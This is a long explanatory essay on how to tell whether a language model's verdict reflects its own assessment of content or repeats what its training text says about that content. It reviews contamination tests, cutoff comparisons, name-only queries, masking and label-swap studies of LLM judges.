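# Telling a language model's own judgment from repeated opinion

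## What separates a model's own judgment from a repeated opinion?

Large language models, which are computer programs that learn from a large body of writing to produce text, are now also used as judges. A model may grade an essay, review a scientific paper, advise on whether an act is wrong, or check another model's work. Its verdict is its *own judgment* if it depends on the features of the thing being judged and would stay the same if what people say about that thing changed. A *secondhand verdict* depends on what others have said, and would stay the same even if the thing itself changed. Both can be expressed in the same words, so a single answer rarely shows which kind it is.

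For its post *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026), the comparison website ModelCompare asked twelve AI models from ten laboratories for their most controversial opinion of humans, three times each. The prompt, which Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) reproduced, included the instruction "Give your own honest view, not a survey of opinions". In the version of 22 October (the counts grew later, as the site added models), one attempt ended in a refusal. Of the other 35 answers, 29 gave what the site counted as a single view, that people take their beliefs from their group and find the reasons afterwards. One of Kimi K3's versions was "Humans don't have beliefs; they have memberships". All twelve models gave this view at least once, and seven gave it every time.

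This illustrates the point but is fairly weak evidence. The site's staff sorted the answers by hand, and did so generously. Nine of the 29 mention no group, loyalty or status, including GPT-6 Astra's remark about people making convenience look like principle. Nobody tried a neutral prompt for comparison, so the word "controversial" may have partly shaped the answers. Nobody asked a panel of people the same question either.

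If the overlap is real, the twelve models may have each considered humanity and reached the same judgment, which should count as some evidence for it. They may also agree because they learned from much the same writing and are repeating it. ModelCompare favors this second explanation, according to Tech Times UK, but the exercise didn't test it.

Philosophers had worked out what hangs on the difference well before there were chatbots to ask. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who decides whom to believe by counting the experts on each side, and imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Learning that the guru accepts some hypothesis H may be evidence for H. Learning that a follower accepts it too adds nothing, and the probabilities show why. The first believer, X, shifts the odds on H by the ratio

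P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

A second believer, Y, multiplies the result by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

This factor equals 1 if Y is equally likely to go along with X whether H is true or false. Even a follower who goes along only 40 percent of the time is just as uninformative, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

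Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model endorses a claim 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 40 percent when it is false. One endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Twelve endorsements that are independent, given whether the claim is true, multiply the odds by 2¹², or 4,096. If eleven of the twelve only reflect the first, the odds stay doubled. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If Coady is right, a dependent opinion can sometimes add weight, but we would still need more than a count of opinions to know how much.

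Goldman also left room for a judge who starts from X's view but agrees only after listening to X's reasons and looking for flaws that X never considered. This judgment is partly autonomous, so the agreement is worth something. A model that has read everything on a question might be doing this, or it might be like the guru's follower. One can at least ask a human witness how they reached their view. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) describes a man who condemns Alice because two acquaintances speak against her, when both are relying on the same third person, Eve. Cross-examination would reveal this. The essay calls model text "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", in which nobody can trace a shared source like Eve.

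Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how alike models are by giving more than 70 of them 100 open-ended requests and collecting 50 responses per model to each. They converted the responses to vectors and used the closeness of the vectors to measure similarity, which averaged 71 to 82 percent between different models. They could not establish the cause, but suggested shared data or training on text that other models had written. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that answers to the same prompt resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent already passed the earlier study's threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained after that correction. Schaeffer's team also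 collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, of which 80.5 percent compared time to a river.

Neither team asked people for their metaphors, and quite a few people would presumably have said "river" too. Agreement also varies a lot with the question. *AI Model Groupthink* (Magic Numbers, 2026) asked twelve models for top-three lists (books, castles, paint colors), telling each to give its "own independent opinion", and scored each against the other eleven. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the scores ran from 0.32 to 0.59. Neither agreement nor an instruction to be independent is strong evidence of whether a judgment is a model's own, because competent judges agree about easy cases and people who copy from different sources can disagree. It helps more to look at how a model reaches a verdict.

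### How training text becomes a verdict

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a very large collection of text, one word or word fragment at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the actual continuation more probable. The procedure does not separately measure truth or quality. For a well-known novel, the collection may contain the book itself and almost certainly contains the *discourse* about it, such as reviews, rankings, lecture notes and forum arguments. A model predicts the next line of a review better if it has learned what reviewers usually write about that book, and the next line of a proof better if it has learned which steps follow from which. Pretraining therefore rewards both repetition and something closer to assessment, in a mixture that can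 differ from one subject to the next.

The early benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehoods* for false answers that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text. Its 817 questions cover topics on which popular belief is often wrong, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model at the time answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they were better imitators. They did better on matched trivia questions that did not involve a misconception, so size did not simply make them worse at questions of that form.

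Those scores are too old to be a guide to the models of 2026, but the mechanism is still worth knowing. The test can expose a repeated opinion only where the common opinion is false. If a model repeats a true opinion, it passes, and its results can't be distinguished from those of a model that worked the answer out.

*Post-training* is the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers use example conversations, ratings from people or other models, and tasks with checkable results, such as code that has to run. This stage produces the assistant's manner and most of its refusals. Rewarding correct solutions favors working out the answer, however unpopular it is, while rewarding the model for pleasing raters favors whatever most raters like. A single scale of quality, averaged over many people, is itself a kind of received opinion. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human ratings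 for each of a large set of model responses. They found that models, LLM judges (language models used to score text) and reward models (trained to predict human ratings) tracked those ratings less well where the raters' tastes diverged, even when the responses were of similar overall quality.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered its training text, and it can be well before the model's release. In the table that Magic Numbers compiled, a DeepSeek model released in July 2026 had knowledge through May 2025, and Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, had knowledge through December 2025. The makers of some models had published no date. A review that appeared after the cutoff cannot have shaped the model's weights, though a model with web search may still read it when answering. The cutoff is therefore useful to anyone who wants a model's verdict on a book or paper before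 the model has been trained on reviews of it.

### Four sources of a verdict

A model asked to judge a short story may call it excellent for several reasons. It may be responding to the item itself, because the dialogue works and the ending follows from what came before. It may be repeating the discourse, because the story won a prize and the training text is full of praise for it. It may encourage everyone, because raters rewarded encouragement during the developer's training. Or it may be agreeing with a user who mentioned being proud of the story. The tendency to agree with whatever view the user has stated is called *sycophancy*.

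A tester can deal with these influences separately. Sycophancy is the easiest to remove, since the user can withhold their opinion. The developer's influence is harder to isolate because it is present in every answer and sometimes leads the model to decline to answer. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to arguments on contested issues, recorded Claude Opus 4 declining to give a stance on gun control in 83.3 percent of queries and on legal abortion in 37.8 percent. Adding arguments to the prompt, even balanced ones, made refusals far rarer. Evidently the model could produce a stance, but post-training had stopped it from doing so when the prompt contained no arguments. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model has no verdict, and a neutral reply is only slightly better evidence.

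Every model that went through the full benchmark had some issues on which one-sided arguments failed to shift its stance. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved 12.2 percent towards a ban on TikTok after reading arguments against the ban. When a model's stance doesn't change, the model may already have had good reasons for it, or the stance may be a default that no argument affects, and the size of the shift alone isn't enough to tell which.

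### A definition by dependence

With the user's view withheld and the model held constant, two of the four sources remain. Write the verdict as

V = f(C, D)

where C is the content of the thing judged and D is the discourse about it. The definition then comes down to a pair of questions. Does V move when C changes and D stays fixed? Does V move when D changes and C stays fixed?

| V moves with the content | V moves with the discourse | What the model is giving |
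|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Its own judgment |
| No | Yes | A secondhand verdict |
| Yes | Yes | A mixture |
| No | No | A fixed response, such as a refusal or praise for everything |

Most real cases probably fall in the third row, so the distinction is a matter of degree. Suppose a model gives a story 8 out of 10. It gives 7 when told that critics dislike the story, and 4 when shown a version with the ending ruined and the reputation intact. The score drops four points when the content changes and one when the reported opinion changes, so the judgment is mostly the model's own. The same model might give a famous story 9, still give it 9 when the ending is ruined, and give it 5 when the reputation is removed. There is no reason to expect the same balance for every subject, or even for every story.

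These figures need some care because the size of a shift in the verdict depends on how large a change the tester made, and a ruined ending and a bad review can't be measured on the same scale. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a shift counts only if it is larger than the variation from repeating the same question. The change in content has to be one that should alter the verdict; a change of font, for example, should not affect a reviewer's opinion of a paper.

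Holding one term fixed is hard in practice. A tester can change the discourse in the prompt by attaching a different author's name or an invented review, but this doesn't change the discourse the model absorbed in training. The content is easy to edit, but if the edited item resembles a familiar one, the model may still give the familiar answer. Work on moral competence in models uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a good imitation of it. For policy questions, the tester also has to decide where content (C) ends and discourse (D) begins. One natural choice is to count an argument about gun control as content, because it gives reasons, and a report that most economists hold some view as discourse.

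One advantage of the definition is that it doesn't depend on whether a model has opinions in any richer sense. TsviBT holds that the thinking behind a text matters, since identical texts can come from different processes, and that model text has no mind behind it. We can accept the point about processes and leave the point about minds open. Two processes that produce the same text once will usually produce different texts when the input changes, and we can look for that difference in an experiment.

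Under this definition, a model can also judge for itself and be badly wrong, or repeat the textbook and be correct. Moving with the discourse is often sensible. If fifty referees have found an error in a proof, a judge would be foolish to ignore them. How the model reached its answer may not matter to someone who wants the settled answer to a well-studied question, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a second opinion or a verdict on work that nobody has reviewed yet. It also matters to anyone counting several models as several votes, where the concern is *error correlation*, the degree to which judges are wrong on the same items.

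### Borrowed standards and borrowed verdicts

The most serious objection is that people cannot meet the definition either. Nobody invents the idea of a fair trial or a well-made plot alone. A critic's taste comes from other critics, teachers and books. If learning from others makes a verdict secondhand, then every human verdict is secondhand and the distinction is useless.

Learning a standard from other people is different from repeating their verdict. The D in the formula covers only what people say about the particular thing being judged, not everything the judge has ever learned. Suppose a student learns from a textbook that a drug trial needs a control group, then finds an unpublished trial flawed because it has none. The student's verdict would change if the trial had a control group, but not if the student heard that everyone in the department admired the study. A model can meet the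 same test, even though it learned all its standards from text.

Kant drew this distinction in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He describes a young poet who remains convinced that his poem is beautiful, even though the public and his friends disagree. The poet may adapt his work to please them, but he changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgment. Kant calls this the autonomy of taste, and he calls it heteronomy to let other people's judgments decide one's own. He also thinks taste needs examples more than any other faculty does, so he separates *following* a predecessor from *imitating* one. A follower goes to the sources the predecessor drew on and learns how to use them. Kant accepts that what many others have seen can be adequate proof on a matter of fact, even for someone who saw something else, but he thinks their disagreement about beauty can only make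 that person doubt his judgment, not show that it is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether morality is more like fact or more like taste in this respect. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) sets out several explanations of what might be wrong with taking a moral belief on trust. One explanation is that people should instead seek *moral understanding* and use it to make their judgments. In a standard example from Hills's earlier work, Eleanor likes meat, learns that eating it raises moral questions, and accepts that it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Many readers feel that something is missing, even if the friend is right.

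Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks the unease about relying on moral testimony comes from peculiar examples. In ordinary life people often ask for moral advice, and have good reason to. A couple wondering whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents for more wedding money might ask a friend, who, unlike them, has no stake in the answer. Someone who is bad at noticing rudeness may do well to have a friend read her emails before she sends them. Sliwa compares this to a doctor showing a colleague an X-ray, and adds that taking such advice can improve one's own judgment. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can pass on understanding when speaker and hearer work together and the hearer does not simply defer. If that is right, it matters what sort of text a model learned from. It could learn a standard for judging plots from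 reviews that explain why a plot fails, but little beyond the verdicts from star ratings.

Sliwa also doubts that there is a sharp line between accepting a norm and learning to apply it, which is a problem for the reply. People learn what "unfair" means largely from cases that others have already labeled unfair, so in borderline cases the standard consists of earlier verdicts. Some cases also fall between judgment and repetition. A model might mark down every piece of fan fiction because people look down on fan fiction in the text it learned from. It has then borrowed an opinion of fan fiction in general, but not of the particular story. The test by dependence still applies, though its result is a matter of degree. It compares the model's scores for two pieces of fan fiction, one much better than the other, to see how much of the difference in quality the scores reflect.

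Even this doesn't cover the ModelCompare question, which names humans but supplies nothing about them that a tester could change. The models had to rely overwhelmingly on what people have written about people, and C and D are nearly the same. A more informative test would give the models something to examine, such as a committee's voting record, and ask how far the members put belonging ahead of truth. In one version of the record, members would stick with their faction, and in another they would regularly break with it. A model with its own judgment would give different answers for the two versions.

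## How can one tell whether the model already knew the verdict?

Before editing a story or inventing a review, a tester can take the easy first step of finding out what the model had already learned about the work it is judging. The model can't be repeating an opinion of a particular story if its training text contained none. Its verdict may still be its own even if the text contained many, but the tester has to investigate further.

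*Contamination* means that the training text contained the test item, its answer or its reception. Training text can contain any one of these without the others. For example, it may include hundreds of reviews of a copyrighted novel but not the novel itself, or the full text of an obscure story that no critic ever mentioned. Most contamination tests check for the item, but the reception matters more if the concern is that the model is repeating other people's verdicts.

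### Was the text in the training data?

The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a passage, often with the name of the book or dataset it came from, and ask for the rest. A long exact match is strong evidence of memorization if the passage could plausibly have continued in many other ways. Running the same test on passages in the same style that the model can't have seen shows how much overlap to expect by chance. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites work by Golchin and Surdeanu, who used such prompts on benchmark questions and found pervasive memorization.

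Failure to complete a passage is much weaker evidence than success. A model can learn a plot or an argument without being able to recite the sentences, and post-training may have taught it not to recite copyrighted text. Success can also mislead, because famous passages are often quoted elsewhere, and a model may reproduce the opening line of a novel without having been trained on the second page.

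*Membership inference* doesn't need the model to recite anything. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the successive tokens (words or word fragments) of a text, which tend to be higher if the text was in its training. The basic score is the average loss,

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens. A low loss means a predictable text. But plain or repetitive prose is predictable to any model, so researchers have devised corrections. One method averages only the least predictable fifth of the tokens, since a memorized passage should hold few surprises even there. A refinement of it also takes account of how probable the model found the alternatives at each position. Two others divide the loss by a measure of how well an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, or by the loss of a second model.

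In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) applied the basic score and all four corrections to seven small open-weight models, whose training text ended at various dates between October 2019 and March 2024. They used 42,800 short prompts about 50 large American companies, each with a date between 2019 and mid-2024, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at". For many of these dates, only some of the models had trained on text from the time, and the test was whether the scores could distinguish those models from the rest.

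The methods did about as well as guessing once the team accounted for differences between the models. The team measured success by the AUC, which here is the probability that a score ranks a model that had trained on the date above one that had not, so guessing would give 0.5. The raw scores reached 0.64 to 0.99, depending on the method. But a newer model with 7 billion parameters predicts almost any text better than GPT-2 does, and it also has a later cutoff, so the raw scores mostly reflected which model was being tested. When the team put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

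One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to be an exception, because its scores separated earlier prompts from later ones with an AUC of 0.93. If memory explained this, the scores should also separate prompts from just before and just after the model's cutoff, which differ in little else. Within three months of the cutoff, however, the AUC was 0.38, worse than guessing. The 0.93 therefore reflected some slow change in the scores over the years rather than memory.

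Roy and colleagues were initially more hopeful. The first version of their paper reported that filtering out "contaminated" forecasts improved a trading strategy by 49 percent. The second version withdraws this claim because they had charged trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. They also found that their combined score perfectly separated dates before and after the cutoff simply because one of its inputs was the distance to the cutoff.

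These results come from small models and from template sentences that probably never appeared word for word in any training text. I expect membership inference to do better on a whole novel.

The earlier work the paper reviews is also discouraging. Duan and colleagues found that the methods performed close to chance on pretraining data. On nine published test sets, Das and colleagues got better results with methods that never used the model, because the "seen" and "unseen" texts differed in ways those methods could detect. Several of the model-based methods also need the probability of every token in the prompt, which commercial services don't provide, so outsiders can't use them on the strongest closed models.

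Even a perfect test of this kind would only show whether the book was in the training text. If a model had trained on the reviews but not on the book, the test would not detect that it had already seen the verdict.

### Before and after the cutoff

Another approach is to compare a model's results on items from before and after its knowledge cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, memory has probably helped. The comparison applies to memory of answers and critical reception as well as texts. For opinions, the relevant date is when the reviews appeared, so a 1925 story that critics rediscovered after the cutoff counts as mostly new.

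But later items also differ from earlier ones in other ways. The questions may be harder, or the markets calmer. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) dealt with this by comparing two models, GPT-3.5 with a cutoff of September 2021 and GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023. Both were given economic figures, such as an inflation rate with its forecast and previous value, and asked whether the news would strengthen or weaken a currency. Changes in the world after September 2021 affected both models, but only GPT-4o could have seen them in training. If that exposure mattered, the two models' results should have diverged after that date.

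They did not do so to any significant degree. But the main regression is a weak test because it compared the average level of the two models' signals, not their accuracy. If memory raised the signals for some currencies and lowered them for others, the average could stay the same. The correlation between the two sets of signals also stayed high, which is better evidence. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to reveal a small difference.

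The safest test is to ask the model before the answer exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* does this for American economic statistics, collecting models' estimates before the official release. For a new novel, one would record the model's verdict before the first review appears. This method does not work for most of what people would like to test, including every famous book. Telling a model to pretend that it is 2015 does not solve this. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that such instructions did not stop models from recalling later economic data.

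### Asking with only the name

A *name-only query* gives the model the name or date of a thing and asks for the verdict, but withholds the thing itself. The model's answer must then come from its training or from a guess. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) develops a version for stock prices that includes a way to check whether the model's memory affects its other answers.

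Finance researchers often show a model an old headline, ask whether the news is good or bad for the company's shares, and compare the answer with the next day's return. If the training text included later coverage of the same event, the model may be remembering the return rather than judging the headline. Gao and his coauthors therefore sent Llama-3.3-70B a second prompt, in which they gave the company's name, stock ticker and the date of the next trading day, and asked whether the closing price had gone up or down. The model had to rely on what it recalled about that date and answer only "up", "down" or "unknown".

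The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each of the three permitted answers and defined the *Lookahead Propensity* as

LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The difference, P(up) − P(down), gives the direction.

Kodak is the study's most vivid case. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a government loan of $765 million to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318 percent. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". The headline in the study already reported that the shares had tripled, so a model could have called it good news without remembering anything, but the query shows that this model did not need the headline.

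Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, LAP averaged 0.41. It was at least 0.95 for about 23 percent of the company-days, while for 42 percent the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown". But LAP measures how readily the model gives a direction, not whether that direction is correct, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether the recalled direction predicted the actual return. It did so only weakly, and only on days with high LAP. A rise of one standard deviation in P(up) − P(down) went with a return 0.127 percentage points higher, about 3 percent of the standard deviation of daily returns. On an ordinary day, then, much of the model's confident recall must have been guesswork.

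### Does the model use what it remembers?

A model may remember an outcome and still judge the headline on its merits. Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

forecast = μ(X) + γ · L · ε,

where μ(X) is what the headline X supports, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen, L is how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ is how far that memory leaks into the forecast. If γ is zero, the memory does no harm. If γ is positive, forecasts should track outcomes more closely where L is large. LAP stands in for L, and the researchers estimate

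return = φ · S + η · LAP + δ · (S × LAP) + company and date effects + error,

where S is the model's verdict on the headline: 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The interaction term, δ, captures whether the verdict predicts returns better on the days the model seems to remember.

Without the LAP terms, each one-step increase in S was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With them, the increase in return was 0.141 points when LAP was 0. The estimate of δ was 0.162, so the increase was 0.303 points when LAP was 1, more than twice as much. Raising LAP by one standard deviation (0.415) added 0.067 points, about 32 percent of the original 0.21. This percentage describes how the effect varies with LAP, not how much of the model's accuracy came from memory.

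The model's training text ended in December 2023. For 2024, the highest LAP in 7,806 queries was below 0.0001, and the interaction was no longer statistically significant. The headline verdicts still predicted returns, so the model could evidently draw useful information from a headline without having seen what happened next. The effect was larger than before, at 0.436 points per step. Someone who only compared results before and after the cutoff would have found no decline, and might have concluded that memory played no part.

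The collapse in LAP fits the researchers' explanation, but it is so complete that it may have another cause. A model that has learned its own cutoff date can answer "unknown" to any later date, however much or little it remembers about the company. The proof behind the interaction also assumes that LAP is unrelated to the strength of the news and to the size of the surprises, and Kodak is a good reason to doubt this. Dramatic events get more coverage, so the model remembers them better. They also move prices further, so a correct "good" goes with a larger gain even if the model is only reading the headline.

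Gao and colleagues expect the period after the cutoff to help expose such confounds. But LAP is close to zero throughout that period, so it can hardly distinguish dramatic days from quiet ones. A direct measure of press coverage, used both before and after the cutoff, would be more convincing.

Their second application gives this worry some support. The model read transcripts of earnings calls and predicted companies' capital spending two quarters later. Before the cutoff, a rise of one standard deviation in LAP strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12 percent. After the cutoff, the name-only signal still predicted capital spending (t = 2.98), although the outcomes came too late for the model to have memorized them. The signal's values were very small by then. The regression also controlled for industry but not for individual companies, so the signal may have picked up lasting differences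 between companies. If so, a name-only query can reflect general knowledge of a company as well as memory of a particular result.

Izadyar asked GPT-4o in a similar query whether each currency had risen or fallen in each month, and built an imaginary portfolio from the answers. Over the period to October 2023, this "pure hindsight portfolio" had a Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe rate, divided by its volatility) of 0.91. It did best in the 2008 financial crisis and made little after the cutoff. Izadyar's actual strategy used verdicts about undated economic figures, and its returns tended to move in the opposite direction to the hindsight portfolio's. So the model had memorized useful information about exchange rates but apparently did not use it when the prompt left out the date.

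Such a result is reassuring only to the extent that a direct question brings out what a model has stored. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a test reveals only a lower bound on memorization. A detailed headline might prompt recall that a bare date did not, in which case a low LAP would not prove ignorance. They also argue that skill and memory cannot be told apart for events before the cutoff, because any forecast is consistent with both. This seems right about a single forecast. A regression over thousands of forecasts can do better, but only with assumptions about how memory and difficulty are related, such as those Kodak puts in doubt.

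### From remembered prices to remembered opinions

The same design could work for opinions. The tester would give the model only a story's title and author and ask whether critics thought the story was good or bad, with "unknown" as a third option. P(good) + P(bad) would measure how strongly the model recalls a reception, and P(good) − P(bad) would measure how far its answer leans toward good or bad. In a separate session, the model would read the story without its title and score it. The critics' average rating would replace the stock return, and the tester would check whether the model's scores follow that rating more closely for stories whose reception it recalls. For submitted research papers, the reviewers' decision could replace the critics' rating.

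Suppose the model's scores correlate with critics' ratings at 0.3 among stories it can't identify and at 0.7 among stories whose reception it remembers (the numbers are invented). That gap would suggest the model is borrowing the critics' opinions. Agreement alone would not be enough evidence, since a model with good taste would also agree with critics. The stock market is different because the return is a fact separate from anyone's opinion of the headline.

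Fame would be a confound here as well. Well-known stories have more reviews, so their average ratings are steadier and easier to match, whether or not the model has memorized them. Comparing stories with similar numbers of reviews would help. The tester would also need to include some invented titles. If the model answers that critics admired one of these, its answers about real stories partly measure how readily it guesses. The answer "unknown" also has to be separate from "divided", because a model may have learned that critics disagreed about a book.

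### Scoring stories from their titles

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, came close to this comparison. They had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories: 50 from the literary canon, by writers such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf, 30 from pulp magazines, and 20 written by other language models. In one condition, the model read the story without its title or author, with instructions to cite passages and ignore anything it already knew. In the other, it received only the title and author and had to work out what critics and scholars thought. In both, it scored twelve qualities from 1 to 5, grouped under culture, emotion and philosophical depth.

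The average score was 3.74 from the text and 3.72 from the title and author, and the difference was no more than 0.05 for any group of qualities. Wang and Zhou's optimistic explanation is that the scores reflect real qualities of the stories, which one can discover by reading closely or by consulting the critics. Their more cautious explanation is that the style of a famous story may prompt the model to recall what it has learned about the story, even without the title. They suspect that there is some truth in both, and conclude that the method can be used with equal confidence on stories that have no critical reception.

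Equal averages don't establish that conclusion. If one story gets 5 from its text and 1 from its title, and another gets 1 and 5, both conditions average 3 even though each story's two scores are four points apart. Wang and Zhou tested whether the average difference was zero, but they don't report how closely each story's two scores match. Their appendix gives averages by category (4.02 for canonical stories, 3.85 for pulp and 2.83 for machine-written ones), but it pools the two conditions.

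The machine-written stories are the most informative part of the experiment because no critic had written about them, so the model had no critical consensus to recall. It still scored them from the title and author, and the sample prompt in the paper gave it no way to answer "unknown".

The published figures allow a rough check on those scores. If half of the scores came from each condition, and the standard deviations cover the individual scores from both, as seems likely from the paper's counts, then each condition's average must be within one standard deviation of the overall average. On the cultural qualities, machine-written stories averaged 2.55 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so their title-only average was at most 3.17. The canonical stories averaged 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.41, so their title-only average was at least 3.55. The model therefore gave the machine-written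 stories lower scores without reading them and without any reviews to remember.

The model presumably treated an unfamiliar title, or something in the author line, as a sign of a minor work. This resembles the earlier case of fan fiction, where a model applies a general opinion of a kind of writing to a particular piece. Such guesses can be right on average, so they could be a third explanation for the equal means, without close reading or recalled criticism of the individual stories.

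Canonical stories led pulp stories by only 0.17 points across both conditions combined. If the title-only scores reflected critics' low opinion of pulp, with a gap of 0.5 points for example, the model must have scored pulp slightly higher than canonical stories when it read the texts. Averages for each category in each condition would show whether this happened, and correlations between the two scores within each category would be much more informative.

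### Does hiding the name help?

Wang and Zhou relied on leaving out the title to keep critics' opinions from influencing the text-only condition. Researchers in finance have tried the same precaution with company names for several years. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the news was good. For the years in the training text, the anonymous headlines gave better results than the originals, although Glasserman and Lin had expected the reverse because the model could have learned what happened next.

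They distinguish two ways in which a company's name can affect the verdict. The model may remember the outcome, which should improve its results. They call this look-ahead bias. Or its general impression of the company may interfere with its reading of the headline, which they call a *distraction effect*. In their example, a model treats a neutral announcement of Google's upcoming earnings as good news because Google was doing well that year. The experiment suggests that distraction hurt the results more than memory helped them, especially for large companies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the finding still suggests that knowing a name and its reputation can make a judgment worse, even when what the model knows is true.

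Removing a company's name does not always conceal its identity. Glasserman and Lin noticed that a headline about Blahblahblah's new iPhone is obviously about Apple, so they also removed up to 20 products and services per company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues nevertheless found that masking fails to prevent recall. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) measured recognition directly by giving models 400 masked sets of company news, each with four candidate companies of similar size from the same sector. Guessing from the candidates' volume of news alone would succeed 28 percent of the time. The paper concludes that "masking hides names, not companies", though a model can recognize a company without remembering what its shares did.

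*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports much better concealment. Its benchmark replaces stock tickers and dates with aliases, and keeps the aliases when a trading agent looks up data. Ten attempts to undo the masking recovered the ticker and date together in at most 1.5 percent of cases. This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to, because naming an exact company and date is far harder than choosing among four companies, and the remaining clues in this benchmark were features such as sector and volatility. Izadyar's undated economic figures were similarly hard to place. When GPT-4o guessed the year of a release, it was right about 6 percent of the time, averaged over the years it named.

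A drug approval or a product launch identifies a company, and fiction is even easier to recognize. Hiding the title of *The Metamorphosis* achieves little because Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect in the first sentence. Removing him and everything else that identifies the story would leave a different story to judge. Finance has a milder version of this problem. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which the information lost by anonymizing company documents often outweighed the reduction in bias.

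A tester who masks a text should therefore ask the model to identify it afterwards. If the model can, it can probably recall the reviews too. A failure to identify the text is encouraging but not conclusive, for the reason Lopez-Lira and his coauthors give. Masking is most useful for a new book by a known author. The text is then harder to identify, and the model has no reviews of the book to remember but plenty of opinions about the author's earlier books.

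## Does the verdict change when only the author or source label changes?

A *label swap* leaves a text unchanged but replaces the author's name on it, rather than removing the name as masking does. For example, a tester might show a model the same story twice, once as the work of a prizewinning novelist and once as the work of a student, and compare the scores. Since only the label changes, any difference beyond the model's ordinary variation comes from the label. In the earlier notation, the tester holds C fixed and changes the part of D that appears in the prompt.

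The test is easy to run, and it works with closed models and with texts that nobody has reviewed. But it can only detect the influence of what the prompt states. A famous story may keep its score under every label because the model identifies the text and repeats the reputation it learned in training, so results from new or obscure texts are much easier to interpret.

### How a model judges

Most label swaps use an LLM judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a judge works. It receives one item, a pair or a list, along with criteria such as fluency or accuracy and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a category, often with an explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used a typical prompt for comparing pairs. The judge reads a question and two answers, considers their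 correctness and clarity, and replies with the number of the better answer and a brief reason.

Researchers have mostly justified LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings are often a poor standard. For one widely used set of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies compared those ratings with scores from LLM judges that used other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one study gave the judge no definition of fluency. Correlation is also weak evidence here because a judge that had memorized the human verdicts would correlate with them very well.

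### Statements from "a person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran one of the largest label-swap experiments. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) write short paragraphs giving the right position on 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs per topic, for a total of 4,800. The same four models then rated their agreement with each paragraph from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others credited the paragraph to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

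When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that the models don't hold the opposing ideologies that people often attribute to them. The high agreement may also be partly due to the texts, because a model that has to state "the right position" in one paragraph usually writes something moderate, which other models have little reason to reject.

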